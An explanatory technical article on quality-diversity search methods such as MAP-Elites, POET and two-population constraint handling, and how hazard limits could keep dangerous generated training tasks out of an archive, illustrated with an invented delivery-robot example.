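# Constrained quality-diversity search for keeping generated tasks out of hazardous regions

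## How quality-diversity search builds an archive of tasks

Quality-diversity (QD) search is a kind of optimization that returns a collection of solutions, each good of its kind and different from the rest, whereas ordinary optimization returns a single best answer. QD search grew out of evolutionary computation, in which a program improves candidate solutions by copying them with random changes and keeping the better copies. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from the French computing laboratory LORIA, lists two prominent recent uses: Meta searched for prompts that would make its Llama 3 language model misbehave, and Google searched for new mathematical results with its AlphaEvolve system.

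Researchers have also begun to use QD search to generate tasks for training an AI system, called the learner. Some of these tasks may be hazardous, meaning dangerous in themselves or likely to teach the learner a dangerous behavior, and anyone running such a search would want to keep them out of the collection. Methods for making QD search obey rules already exist, but researchers developed them mainly for engineering and game design, where a beam must bear its load or a game level must have a way through. They mostly did not write about hazards, so judgments about how well the methods would work against hazardous tasks rest largely on inference.

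### The MAP-Elites loop

*Extract-QD Framework* (2025) calls MAP-Elites the most widely used QD method. Mouret and Clune (2015) first described it in detail in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, using robot design as an example. Each candidate describes one robot body, and its quality might be the robot's speed. The user also picks a few features to spread the search over, such as height, weight and energy used per meter. A candidate's descriptor is its measured values for these features. Dividing each feature's range into intervals produces a grid of cells. Candidates compete only within their own cell, so a tall, heavy robot competes only with other tall, heavy robots. The best candidate found so far in each cell is that cell's elite, and the elites together make up the archive.

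The search starts by generating random candidates and sorting them into their cells. After that it repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite as the parent.
2. Make an altered copy of the parent, by changing it at random (mutation), by mixing it with another elite (crossover), or both.
3. Evaluate the offspring, usually in a simulator, to get its quality and its descriptor.
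4. Look up the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, or if the offspring has higher quality than the elite there, store the offspring and throw any old elite away. Otherwise throw the offspring away.

The loop runs until the time or the computing budget is gone.

Because of step 4, an empty cell accepts any candidate, so even a poor one becomes an elite, and therefore a possible parent, if it arrives first. Step 3 also matters because, as Mouret and Clune point out, nobody can search the grid directly. The program has to build each candidate and measure it, since nobody knows beforehand which description of a robot will lead to which height, weight and energy use. In most cases, hazard can presumably also be scored only after the candidate exists.

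Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to report whether a pattern of interest appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel retina, with wiring cost and modularity as the descriptor. Over 20 runs, it beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and an older QD method on both the quality of the best network found and the share of the grid filled. Most elites had a parent nearby in the grid, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. But the full lineages of four randomly chosen elites passed through many different regions, so a middling candidate in one part of the grid can be an ancestor of a good one elsewhere. Four lineages is a small sample, and they describe the paper as a preliminary draft, though they cite a second study, in another domain, with the same result. This is a problem for forbidding part of the grid, because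 discarding a candidate also discards whatever would have descended from it.

An older method drops quality altogether. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, set out at length, selects candidates only for being different from earlier ones. The novelty score of a candidate $x$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

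Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor, $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how differently two candidates behave, and the user chooses $k$ by experiment. With $k = 3$ and neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 6, the score is 3. The neighbors come from the current population and from a permanent archive, which admits every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold, so candidates in a region stop scoring highly once the search has visited it a few times. Lehman and Stanley describe the result as "a constant pressure to do something new". In their example of a two-legged robot, the search at first rewards falling over in new ways. Once it has used up the ways of falling, the robot has to stay upright for a while, and eventually walk, to do something new. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a way to the exit in 39 of 40 runs, and a search that rewarded getting closer to the exit found one in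 3 of 40.

MAP-Elites favors novelty without computing a novelty score, because an offspring that lands in an empty cell has no existing entry to outperform. Offspring of modest quality therefore enter the archive most easily by landing in empty cells.

### Tasks in place of robots

The candidates in this loop need not be robots. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) runs it on mathematics problems and trains a language model on the archive while the archive is still changing. Each cell is a setting for a word problem, such as professional, economic or recreational life. Quality is learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model solves the problem. It is zero for a problem the model always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 for one it solves half the time. The model also mutates the problems. One prompt has it move a problem to another setting without changing the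 numbers, a second has it add irrelevant sentences, and a third has it change the mathematics and work out the new answer.

Using all three kinds of mutation raised accuracy from 88.0% to 94.1% on a standard set of school problems and from 77.4% to 83.7% on a harder set. Plain training on the original problem templates lowered accuracy on the harder set to 63.4%.

Other systems vary the pattern. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MADRID, which searches for weaknesses in a trained football-playing program. Its candidates are match situations, sorted by ball position into 160 areas of the pitch, and their quality is regret, roughly how much worse the program does than a reference player would. POET, an early relative, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that learn to cross them. OMNI-EPIC writes its tasks as computer code and has no fixed target. According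 to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robot learning, it uses the tasks its learner has mastered as stepping stones, revises and retries the failed ones, and admits new ones using a model of what people find interesting.

A search over tasks inherits the pressure toward the unfamiliar, and several authors treat this as close to the definition of the enterprise. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended when an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Novelty has an exact meaning here. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the product of time $T$ after watching only up to time $t$. Then

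$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system always goes on to produce something harder to predict, but it is also learnable, meaning that watching it for longer reduces the prediction error. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses a definition of this kind to argue that nobody can assess at the start whether the system's later products will be safe. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had already raised this worry in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), where they called for work on safe open-ended search.

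The argument establishes that the search is unpredictable, but not that it is dangerous. Most unfamiliar tasks will be merely odd. The drift also has limits. Lehman and Stanley note that a walking robot's body and the laws of physics allow it only so many behaviors, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that one large training system, AdA, ran out of novelty after about a month because its space of tasks was not rich enough. A fixed grid has a limited number of cells, but a single cell can hold an enormous variety of tasks, especially when a language model writes them. A list of dangers drawn up on the first day will probably cover less and less of what the search finds. A judge, meaning the program or model that scores tasks for hazard, is in the same position as the observer who stopped watching at time $t$, unless somebody keeps retraining it.

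A quality score may not be enough to keep hazardous tasks out of the archive. *DéjàQ* provides some evidence for this, though it concerns invalid problems, not dangerous ones. Röpke and colleagues had a stronger model check the generated problems and found that 22.2% were invalid when the untrained model only changed settings, and 43.7% when it used all three mutations. They had expected learnability to filter these out, since a model seldom "solves" a problem whose stated answer is wrong. It did so before training, but after training the problems with the highest learnability were the most likely to be invalid. They suspect that it is harder for a stronger model to write problems that are new, correct and still difficult, so flawed problems make up more of those that seem difficult. If a quality score can come to favor invalid problems, it would be rash to rely on one to remove hazardous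 tasks, and a separate rule is needed to exclude them.

### Constraints and hazard limits

Such a rule is a constraint. In the usual notation, which Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019) use in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, a candidate $x$ has to satisfy inequalities $g_i(x) \le 0$ and equations $h_j(x) = 0$. A candidate is feasible if it satisfies every constraint and infeasible otherwise. The violation measures how far a candidate is from satisfying a constraint. Michalewicz, in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods*, defines it for an inequality as $\max\{0, g_i(x)\}$, which is zero whenever the candidate complies. For an equation it is $|h_j(x)|$, in practice with a small tolerance (0.0001 in the benchmark that Fioravanzo and Iacca used). Feasibility and quality are measured separately, and *Controllable Exploration of a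 Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) remarks that they are often unrelated.

When the candidates are tasks, researchers usually check whether the learner could do the task at all. *FATE* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot task as feasible if a control program drawn at random from those the robot might start with has more than a negligible chance of being one that succeeds. Nobody can compute that chance exactly, so the system inspects the scene, then runs the task in simulation, and repairs the task if either check fails. The inspection covers reachability, suitability of the objects, physical plausibility and fit with the robot's body, but not harm. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* compares 19 task-generating systems on three tests: whether a task is valid, learnable and relevant. The comparison has no test for harm, although individual systems may screen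 for it in ways the comparison leaves out.

A task can easily pass all of these checks and still be dangerous. *PlanGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety filter for robots' plans, combines 28 scenes with 12 types of physical hazard and generates pairs of tasks, one harmless and one risky, that differ only in one detail of the instruction or the surroundings. A separate step filters out infeasible tasks, so those that remain include some that a robot can carry out but should not. Because the pairs are made deliberately, they don't show how often a random mutation would turn a harmless task into a risky one, but they do show that a single edit can. Making a task feasible can even make it more dangerous. If a harmful task fails only because an object is out of reach, a repair step like FATE's would presumably move the object closer.

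A hazard limit can be written in the same notation as an engineering requirement, but it serves a different purpose. An engineering requirement protects the usefulness of the product, and a design that just misses it may still be worth having. Fioravanzo and Iacca say that some violation, within a tolerance, can be acceptable in exchange for better performance. A hazard limit protects people, or the learner's later conduct, and a task that breaks it does not become acceptable by being very instructive. The two also differ in when violations matter. An engineer looks at the archive after the search has finished and need not care which designs it held earlier. In a system like *DéjàQ*, the learner draws training problems from the archive throughout the search, so it may already have trained on a hazardous task by the time that task is replaced. Even measuring a task's quality requires the learner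 to attempt it, though an attempt is not yet training.

### Four tasks for a delivery robot

This example and its numbers are invented. A QD search generates tasks for a simulated delivery robot. The descriptor is the route's length and the number of people along it. Quality, from 0 to 1, estimates how much the robot would learn. A judge gives each task a hazard score, also from 0 to 1, and the limit is 0.20, so the constraint is $g(x) = \text{hazard} - 0.20 \le 0$.

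| Task | Cell | Quality | Hazard score | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry a parcel across a busy station hall | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B: the same, with a deadline the robot can meet only by brushing past people | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| C: a long suburban route that crosses a road through moving traffic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| D: a mutated copy of C, with a signal at the crossing | 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |

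Plain MAP-Elites does not use the last two columns. A enters cell 1, then B replaces it because B has higher quality. C enters cell 2 because the cell is empty. Later, the loop picks C as a parent and mutates it to produce D, which replaces C because its quality is 0.05 higher. The archive ends up with one forbidden task, B, and one permitted task, D, which came from a forbidden parent. If D had scored 0.45 for quality, C would still be in the archive.

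There are four main views on what to do about B and C:

1. Discard them as soon as the judge has scored them. Cell 1 keeps A, and cell 2 stays empty until a permitted task arrives by some other route.
2. Breed them separately, in a population of rule-breakers whose offspring change sides when they comply. This is the two-population method.
3. Use the size of the violation, either by subtracting a penalty from the quality of B and C or by making the violation part of the descriptor, so that both sit in cells that show how far over the limit they are.
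4. Change the generator so that it never produces B or C in the first place.

All four methods began as engineering choices. In *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, Coello Coello (2002) traces penalties back to work by the mathematician Richard Courant in the 1940s. He also lists outright rejection (the "death penalty") and operators that preserve feasibility, and tests several techniques on the design of a welded beam and a pressure vessel. MAP-Elites likewise took the two-population method from a general-purpose genetic algorithm for constrained problems. In the 1990s, Michalewicz asked whether infeasible candidates should be considered "harmful" and eliminated, but he meant harmful to the progress of the search.

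## The first view: discard every candidate that breaks the rule

Rejection adds one check to the MAP-Elites loop. After evaluating each offspring, the program compares its hazard score with the limit and discards it if the score is higher, even if the offspring has high quality or would fill an empty cell.

If the first archive holds only tasks that passed the check, it will hold only passing tasks throughout the run, because every later entry must pass too. A learner can therefore train on the archive at any point without encountering a failing task. The loop also takes its parents from the archive, so no failing task becomes a parent.

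Rejection also requires only a yes or no from the judge. A judge that can recognize live traffic in a task is good enough, even if it can't measure how much worse one crossing is than another. Nobody has to decide how much quality would make up for a given amount of hazard.

The guarantee depends on the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong. It also does not prevent the generator from producing forbidden tasks. A task must be generated before it can be scored, which matters if its text is itself dangerous, such as a recipe for a poison.

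### The death penalty

In constrained optimization, this approach is called the death penalty. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius describe its early form in *Constrained Novelty Search*, a study of game-level generation. Researchers gave every infeasible candidate a fitness of zero, and under most selection schemes feasible candidates then displaced it. Liapis and his colleagues think this may do little damage where infeasible candidates are rare, but they report two objections.

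Michalewicz argued that rejection loses a good deal of useful genetic material. A candidate that breaks one rule may have everything else right, and rejecting it discards the good parts too. The loss is probably greatest near the boundary between feasible and infeasible candidates. Liapis and colleagues note that the best feasible solution often lies there, and give the example of a cheap component whose risk of failure is just within the safety threshold. Many small changes to such a component would raise its risk above the threshold.

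The other objection is that selection, which compares scores, cannot guide the search at the start if every candidate scores zero. A candidate one small change away from compliance is then no more likely to leave offspring than one far from it, so the search amounts to random guessing until it finds a feasible candidate. If a fraction $p$ of random candidates is feasible, this takes $1/p$ independent guesses on average, or 10,000 when one candidate in 10,000 complies.

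This second objection is probably weaker for hazardous tasks than for machine parts. Most tasks for a delivery robot are harmless, and anyone can write a harmless one to start with, such as carrying a parcel down an empty corridor. The objection would be more serious in a field where most useful tasks are close to something dangerous, such as training a system to handle explosives.

### Minimal criteria novelty search

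Novelty search has no fitness to set to zero, but it does have a novelty score. Lehman and Stanley used this in 2010 in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, which introduced minimal criteria novelty search. A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail test that a candidate must meet to survive or reproduce. Their inspiration was biological: all successful organisms meet the same basic requirements of survival and reproduction, and evolution keeps finding new ways to meet them. With $\rho(x)$ as the ordinary novelty score, the method selects on

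$$\rho_{\mathrm{MC}}(x) = \begin{cases}\rho(x) & \text{if } x \text{ meets every criterion}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Lehman and Stanley tried discarding rule-breaking candidates on mazes without outer walls. According to Liapis and colleagues, plain novelty search did worse there because it explored the area outside the maze, which led the agent away from the exit. That open ground offers many new places to end up, none of them useful. So rejection can help a search as well as restrict it, at least when the forbidden region contains many new but useless outcomes. Hazardous tasks may not form such a region, since some of them, like task B in the delivery example, would teach the robot a lot.

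Lehman and Stanley warned that on a highly constrained problem their method, too, would search at random, and they suggested adding a known feasible candidate to the initial population as a seed. This works because selection favors the seed, the only candidate with a score above zero, and its offspring resemble it, so some of them will probably be feasible too. However, Liapis and colleagues point out that nearly all infeasible offspring of feasible parents still die out, so the search may never leave a small feasible region around the seed.

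Giving hazardous tasks a score of zero is also a weaker safeguard than removing them. A candidate with zero novelty ranks below any candidate with a positive score, but if the whole population scores zero, some of its members will still become parents. The guarantee described above therefore requires deleting failing tasks, and then either supplying a permitted seed or waiting for the generator to produce one.

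### Mazes and agents that test each other

In these methods a person fixes the criterion in advance. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, instead let two evolving populations set it for each other, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer an agent through them. As Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) summarize it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, a network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it.

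The method uses no quality score, descriptor or archive of novel candidates, but a single run produced a broad range of mazes, which grew more complex over time, and networks that solved them. This is encouraging for the rejection view because it shows that a search can stay productive when guided only by pass-or-fail tests.

The tests don't measure harm. A maze passes because some agent has already solved it. If the mazes were robot tasks, one that required something dangerous would pass as soon as a robot had completed it.

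Wang and colleagues also criticize the method on two grounds. Once a network has solved a maze, it is under no pressure to solve it better. And the method immediately deletes any new maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little training, so difficulty can rise only by drift.

### POET's entrance test

POET replaces "already solved" with "looks learnable". Its tasks are two-dimensional obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and each course has its own agent training on it. The first course is flat ground, which serves as an easy seed. A score of 230, together with reaching the far end, counts as solving a course. From time to time POET creates new courses as follows:

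1. Take as parents the courses whose agents score at least 200, which usually means that the agent can reach the end.
2. Mutate the parents to make up to 512 child courses, each with a copy of its parent's agent.
3. Run that copy on the child course and discard the child unless the score lies between 50 and 300.
4. Rank the remaining children by novelty score, comparing their settings with those of present and past courses ($k = 5$).
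5. Try every active agent on the child, both as it is and after one training step there, and keep the best performer. Then apply the 50-to-300 test again, since another agent may find the course too easy.
6. Admit children up to a quota. If there are now more than 20 active courses, retire the oldest.

The upper bound excludes courses from which the agent would learn little. One agent that shuffled along on its knees scored 309 on flat ground, so a new flat course would have been too easy for it. The lower bound excludes courses on which the agent makes almost no progress.

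Wang and colleagues ran POET three times, for about ten days each on 256 processor cores. POET invented and solved courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch. In five direct attempts at each of three such courses, the best scores were 17.9 on the one with wide gaps, 39.6 on the one with rugged ground and 13.6 on the one with high stumps. The agents had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, which avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. In a second comparison, the researchers used the same computing budget to train an agent in small steps from flat ground toward a chosen POET course. This often succeeded on the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed on the two harder ones.

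POET solved courses at the hardest level only when it could exchange agents between courses. The results also show that a search with an entrance test can do well, but not how much the test contributes, because none of the reported comparisons removes it.

The entrance test measures only learnability. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 for a fall. A course could contain any kind of danger to others without changing the score. This could not matter in the original experiments, because a course was defined by a few numbers with fixed maximums, and nothing within those ranges could hurt anyone.

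Wang and colleagues hoped to remove such limits and suggested driving scenarios and the search for new chemical processes as later uses. The title of a follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), includes the phrase "unbounded invention" of challenges. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems whose parts evolve together, divides the field into three stages, each with fewer human-made constraints than the last. As the range of possible tasks widens, the task format becomes less dependable as a way to exclude dangerous ones.

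### Adding a hazard test

On paper the change is small. If $s(t)$ is the learner's score on task $t$ and $h(t)$ is the hazard score, a POET-like system would admit $t$ only if

$$50 \le s(t) \le 300 \quad\text{and}\quad h(t) \le 0.20.$$

The new test is best placed before step 3, so that no agent runs on a task that will fail it. Placing it at the end would be too late to prevent all training, because step 5 already trains copies of the agents on the candidate course.

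Letting a hazardous task in and deleting it later would be much worse, because skills learned on one task can spread to others. In POET's three runs, between 49% and 54% of attempts to replace a course's agent with one from another course succeeded. A copy of the kneeling walker moved from the flat course to one with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. It then replaced the kneeling agent on the flat course. A dangerous habit could presumably spread in the same way, and deleting the course where it was learned would not remove it from the other agents.

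The criterion's learnability test often only postpones a task, because agents that score 20 on a course today may score 100 after more training, and the search can produce that course again. The hazard test, by contrast, excludes a task permanently unless someone changes the limit or the judge.

Adding a second test makes the criterion stricter, which can stall the search. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, found that a simulated world of evolving organisms stagnated when the criterion for reproducing was extremely strict, and also when it was completely relaxed. How much a hazard test tightens the criterion depends on how hazard and difficulty are related. If 50 of 512 children pass the learnability test and a tenth of those are hazardous, 45 remain, and the loss would barely affect the search. But if harder tasks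 also tend to be more dangerous, a growing share of the tasks at the right level of difficulty will exceed the hazard limit as the learner masters the safe ones. The search may then run out of acceptable tasks just when the learner has become capable.

If the qualities of 0.50 to 0.90 mean that all four of the delivery robot's tasks are learnable, a learnability test alone would not change the archive. A hazard test removes B and C, leaving A as the most instructive task in cell 1. This intentionally lowers the cell's best quality from 0.90 to 0.60.

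Discarding C also loses D, which descends from C, even though D complies with the limit. Suppose C descended from A, one mutation in 50 turns the station hall into a road crossing, and one in 50, independently, adds a signal. (These figures are also invented.) If C is kept, the search needs about 50 offspring of A and then about 50 of C to reach D. If C is discarded, both changes have to happen in the same offspring of A, which takes about 2,500 attempts.

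Reversing the order doesn't help in MAP-Elites. A station hall with a pointless signal is permitted, but it lands in cell 1 with the same quality as A, so the loop discards it. A search that ranks candidates by novelty, as POET does, might keep it. How much a search loses by rejecting candidates therefore depends partly on what else it discards, and experiments that compare methods can measure this loss. Someone who foresaw the need for signaled crossings could write D by hand and add it as a seed, but this fills only the gaps that people anticipate.

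## The second view: breed rule-breaking candidates separately

The search can also reach D by keeping C as a parent without letting the learner train on it. The two-population method breeds C with the other rule-breaking candidates, while the learner draws its tasks only from the feasible population.

Part of the case for this view is that discarding infeasible candidates loses useful genetic material. Michalewicz's 1995 paper, *Do not kill unfeasible individuals*, takes its title from this argument. *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues, 2008) builds on the point that the best feasible solution often lies near the boundary of the feasible region. Infeasible candidates just across the boundary are close to that solution, so their feasible offspring will tend to land near it too. These offspring will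 probably also differ from the existing feasible candidates, because their parents survived under a different selection rule.

If the best solution lies well inside the feasible region, the infeasible population may only slow the search down. Kimbrough and colleagues concede that it could even draw the search away from that solution, toward fairly good ones near the edge, and that the death penalty might then do better.

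Breeding from tasks just over the hazard limit could help if the more instructive tasks also tend to be more dangerous, because the best permitted tasks will then have hazard scores just under the limit. There is little to gain if harmless tasks are just as instructive. Nobody has established which is true.

### FI-2Pop

Kimbrough and colleagues call their method the feasible-infeasible two-population genetic algorithm, or FI-2Pop. It works as follows:

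1. Generate random candidates until there are 50 feasible ones or the program has made 5,000 attempts. Do the same for infeasible ones. Either population may start out empty.
2. Choose parents from the feasible population by quality alone, and produce 50 offspring.
3. Test each offspring. The feasible ones stay on that side. The others join the infeasible population, which the program cuts back to the 50 candidates with the smallest total violation.
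4. Choose parents from the infeasible population by violation alone, ignoring quality, and produce 50 offspring.
5. Test these too. The feasible ones join the feasible population, which the program cuts back to 50 by quality. The rest stay on the infeasible side.
6. Return to step 2.

A feasible candidate never mates with an infeasible one. Genetic material moves between the two populations only when an offspring differs from its parents in feasibility. As with rejection, no selection step uses both quality and constraint violation, so nobody has to weigh one against the other.

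The method also guides the search before any feasible candidate exists. In an earlier case study by members of the same group, the search found no feasible solution for more than 2,500 generations but still succeeded. If it had rejected infeasible candidates, it would have been guessing at random for all that time.

Kimbrough and colleagues traced one run on a published test problem to see how the two populations interact. The problem has three continuous variables, four yes-or-no variables and a known best value of 4.5796, where lower is better. The search came within about 0.5% of this value in under 140 generations and matched it to four decimal places by generation 5,000. In each generation, about three of the 50 offspring of infeasible parents were feasible, and five to seven of the 50 offspring of feasible parents were infeasible. The average violation in the infeasible population fell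 from 0.20 around generation 950 to 0.01 at the end, when its members were only just breaking the rules.

The history of the best solution supports the argument about lost material. Its combination of yes-or-no settings first appeared in the feasible population in generation 20, then vanished from it. The combination appeared in the infeasible population in generation 26 and became more common there over the rest of the run.

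This is one run on one problem, although the paper describes the run as typical. The paper does not trace a run without an infeasible population for comparison, but it cites earlier papers by the same researchers in which FI-2Pop beat standard ways of handling constraints.

The infeasible population also produced a solution that broke only one constraint and had a value of 4.47, better than any feasible solution. Kimbrough and colleagues count such solutions as a benefit, because a manager may be willing to pay to relax a constraint. With a hazard limit, such solutions would be instructive tasks that become available if somebody raises the limit.

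### The no-free-lunch theorems

Kimbrough and colleagues also answer the objection that FI-2Pop would be no better than random search. The objection rests on Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, which concern black-box methods, those that learn about a problem only by evaluating candidates. Any two such methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

Schuhmacher, Vose and Whitley later showed that the result holds for a smaller set of problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that if you take any function in the set and reshuffle its values among the candidates, you get another function in the set. FI-2Pop in effect searches for high values of

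$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0\\ M - \lambda g(x) & \text{if } g(x) > 0\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is quality, $g$ is the violation, $\lambda$ is a positive number and $M$ is large enough to keep the second line positive. When the constraints are fixed, an infeasible candidate has the same value of $\tilde f$ whatever the quality function is. Moving that value to some other candidate therefore generally produces a function outside the set. The set is not closed under permutation, and the theorems do not apply to it.

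This removes an objection to FI-2Pop but doesn't show that the method works. Kimbrough and colleagues say it is unknown whether FI-2Pop is better or worse than random search on average for a fixed set of constraints. A hazard limit would count as a fixed constraint if its judge didn't change.

### Novelty search with two populations

*Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2013) adapts FI-2Pop, which looks for a single best solution, to novelty search. Penalties are awkward to define there, because the program could either lower an infeasible candidate's novelty score or shorten its distance from its feasible neighbors. Keeping separate populations avoids that choice. In both versions the paper proposes, feasible candidates compete on novelty, which the program measures only against other feasible candidates. The versions differ in how they treat infeasible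 candidates.

In feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS), infeasible candidates compete on how close they are to being feasible. Liapis and colleagues generated maps for strategy games, in which paths must connect all the players' bases and all the resources. They defined the distance from feasibility as

$$d_{\mathrm{inf}} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2u_b}{b(b-1)} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{u_r}{rb}$$

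where $b$ and $r$ are the numbers of bases and resources, $u_b$ is the number of pairs of bases with no path between them, and $u_r$ is the number of base-resource pairs with no path. This is the average of two shares. A map with 3 bases and 4 resources has 3 pairs of bases and 12 base-resource pairs. If one of the 3 and three of the 12 have no path, the distance is about 0.29.

In feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS), infeasible candidates also compete on novelty, with their own novelty archive. They may drift away from the feasible region, but they may also find a separate part of it that FINS would miss because it pushes infeasible candidates toward the nearest edge. In the map experiments, FINS found feasible maps sooner when they were rare, and FI2NS tended to produce more varied maps when feasible ones were common.

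If applied to hazardous tasks, FINS would reward forbidden tasks for becoming less dangerous, so it would need a judge that can grade how hazardous a task is. FI2NS would need only a yes-or-no judgment of whether a task is forbidden. But it would reward forbidden tasks for differing from earlier forbidden tasks, so it would in effect search for new kinds of danger.

### Constrained MAP-Elites

In *Talakat*, Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018) brought the two populations into MAP-Elites. They generated levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player must dodge a very large number of projectiles. Each level is a script that sets up spawners, invisible objects that emit bullets or more spawners. Plain MAP-Elites gave poor results because some scripts created millions of spawners in a fraction of a second and slowed the search down. In their version, Constrained MAP-Elites, every cell holds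 a feasible and an infeasible population. An offspring can land in a different cell from its parent, in the other population, or both.

A game-playing program tries each level, and its play determines three descriptors:

- Entropy is roughly how often the player has to change what it is doing.
- Risk is the number of squares near the player that contain bullets.
- Distribution is the number of squares on the whole screen that contain bullets.

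Each descriptor takes 11 values, which makes 1,331 cells. Each cell holds up to 50 candidates, shared between its two populations. A level is feasible if the number of spawners stays within a fixed maximum and if at least ten bullets are on the screen in more than half of the frames. The quality of a feasible level depends on how long the program survives.

An infeasible level's score is its survival measure multiplied by the percentage of frames that contain bullets. This differs from FI-2Pop, which ignores quality in its infeasible population. Rewarding quality among infeasible candidates is probably a bad idea for hazardous tasks, because it would favor the forbidden tasks that are most useful for learning.

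A generation consists of 100 rounds of breeding. If a cell then holds more than 50 levels, the program removes the worst ones, starting with the infeasible population. A cell with 50 feasible levels therefore keeps no infeasible ones.

Khalifa and colleagues made nine 24-hour runs, one for each combination of three levels of dexterity and three levels of strategy in the game-playing program. Low dexterity forced the program to repeat its actions for more frames, and low strategy gave it less time to think. The most capable version of the program took the longest to test levels, so its run completed about 180 generations, compared with about 1,700 for the least capable version.

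The number of levels the program could survive to the end generally grew during a run. Runs with a more dexterous player found more survivable levels with high entropy, so the method produced levels that suited one player and would be too hard for another. The strategy setting did not noticeably affect the three descriptors.

The run with medium dexterity and medium strategy found far fewer high-performing levels than the others. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its population may have failed to mutate favorably, but they do not know the cause. They ran each setting only once, so they cannot tell whether the setting or chance caused the shortfall. A similar failure in a task generator would leave the learner short of tasks. The experiment also had no run that discarded infeasible levels, so it does not measure how much the infeasible populations contributed.

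### FI-MAP-Elites

*Design Space Exploration of Shell Structures Using Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Sfikas, Liapis and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler arrangement called FI-MAP-Elites. It has two complete archives, one for feasible candidates and one for infeasible ones, with one elite in each cell. Feasible candidates compete on quality, and infeasible ones compete on closeness to feasibility. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* applies the method to floor plans and adds that the program takes parents from the two archives in turn.

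Sfikas and colleagues designed curved concrete shells. A design was feasible if no part of it moved more than 5 or 6 centimeters under load, depending on the case. The feasible and infeasible archives had 256 cells each, and each run evaluated 50,000 designs. On average, the feasible archive filled 94% and 89% of its cells in two simple cases and 67% in a more complex one. An ordinary optimizer covered less than 1%. This comparison shows the value of searching for diversity, but not whether two archives are better than one archive that rejects infeasible designs.

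The infeasible archive was at least as full as the feasible one, at 100%, 99.8% and 68%. An infeasible elite stays in its cell until a candidate closer to feasibility replaces it, even if the matching cell in the feasible archive is filled. At the end of a run, about half of the stored designs broke the limit, and the software gives the user both archives. The floor-plan tool shows its user only feasible designs, and a task generator would similarly need to keep the infeasible archive from the learner.

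FI-MAP-Elites calculates quality only for feasible candidates, which suits hazardous tasks because the learner would never have to attempt a forbidden one. This works only if the program can determine the hazard score and the descriptor without using the learner.

### The delivery tasks under FI-MAP-Elites

Suppose that FI-MAP-Elites is generating tasks for the delivery robot and the four tasks arrive in alphabetical order.

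| New task | Violation | Feasible archive afterwards | Infeasible archive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: station hall | 0 | A in cell 1 | empty |
| B: station hall with a tight deadline | 0.15 | A in cell 1 | B in cell 1 |
| C: road crossing through traffic | 0.20 | A in cell 1 | B in cell 1, C in cell 2 |
| D: C with a signal | 0 | A in cell 1, D in cell 2 | B in cell 1, C in cell 2 |

B has a quality of 0.90, but the program never calculates it, and B cannot replace A in the feasible archive. C breaks the limit by more than B, but it stays in the infeasible archive because it is the only task in its cell there. When it is the infeasible archive's turn to supply a parent, the program can pick C, add a signal by mutation and get D. D meets the limit, so it goes into cell 2 of the feasible archive, which is still empty.

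Without a grid, as in FI-2Pop, all infeasible candidates compete with one another, so a full population would discard C before B, and D would lose its parent.

The invented mutation rates from the rejection example, one in 50 for each of the two changes, allow a rough estimate of the time saved. Suppose A and B are already in place. The program picks A on every other step, so C appears after about 100 steps. It then picks C on about one step in four, so D appears after about 200 more. That makes about 300 steps in total, compared with about 2,500 for a search that discards C. If nearly all useful permitted tasks had permitted parents, the program would use half its steps on the infeasible archive with little benefit.

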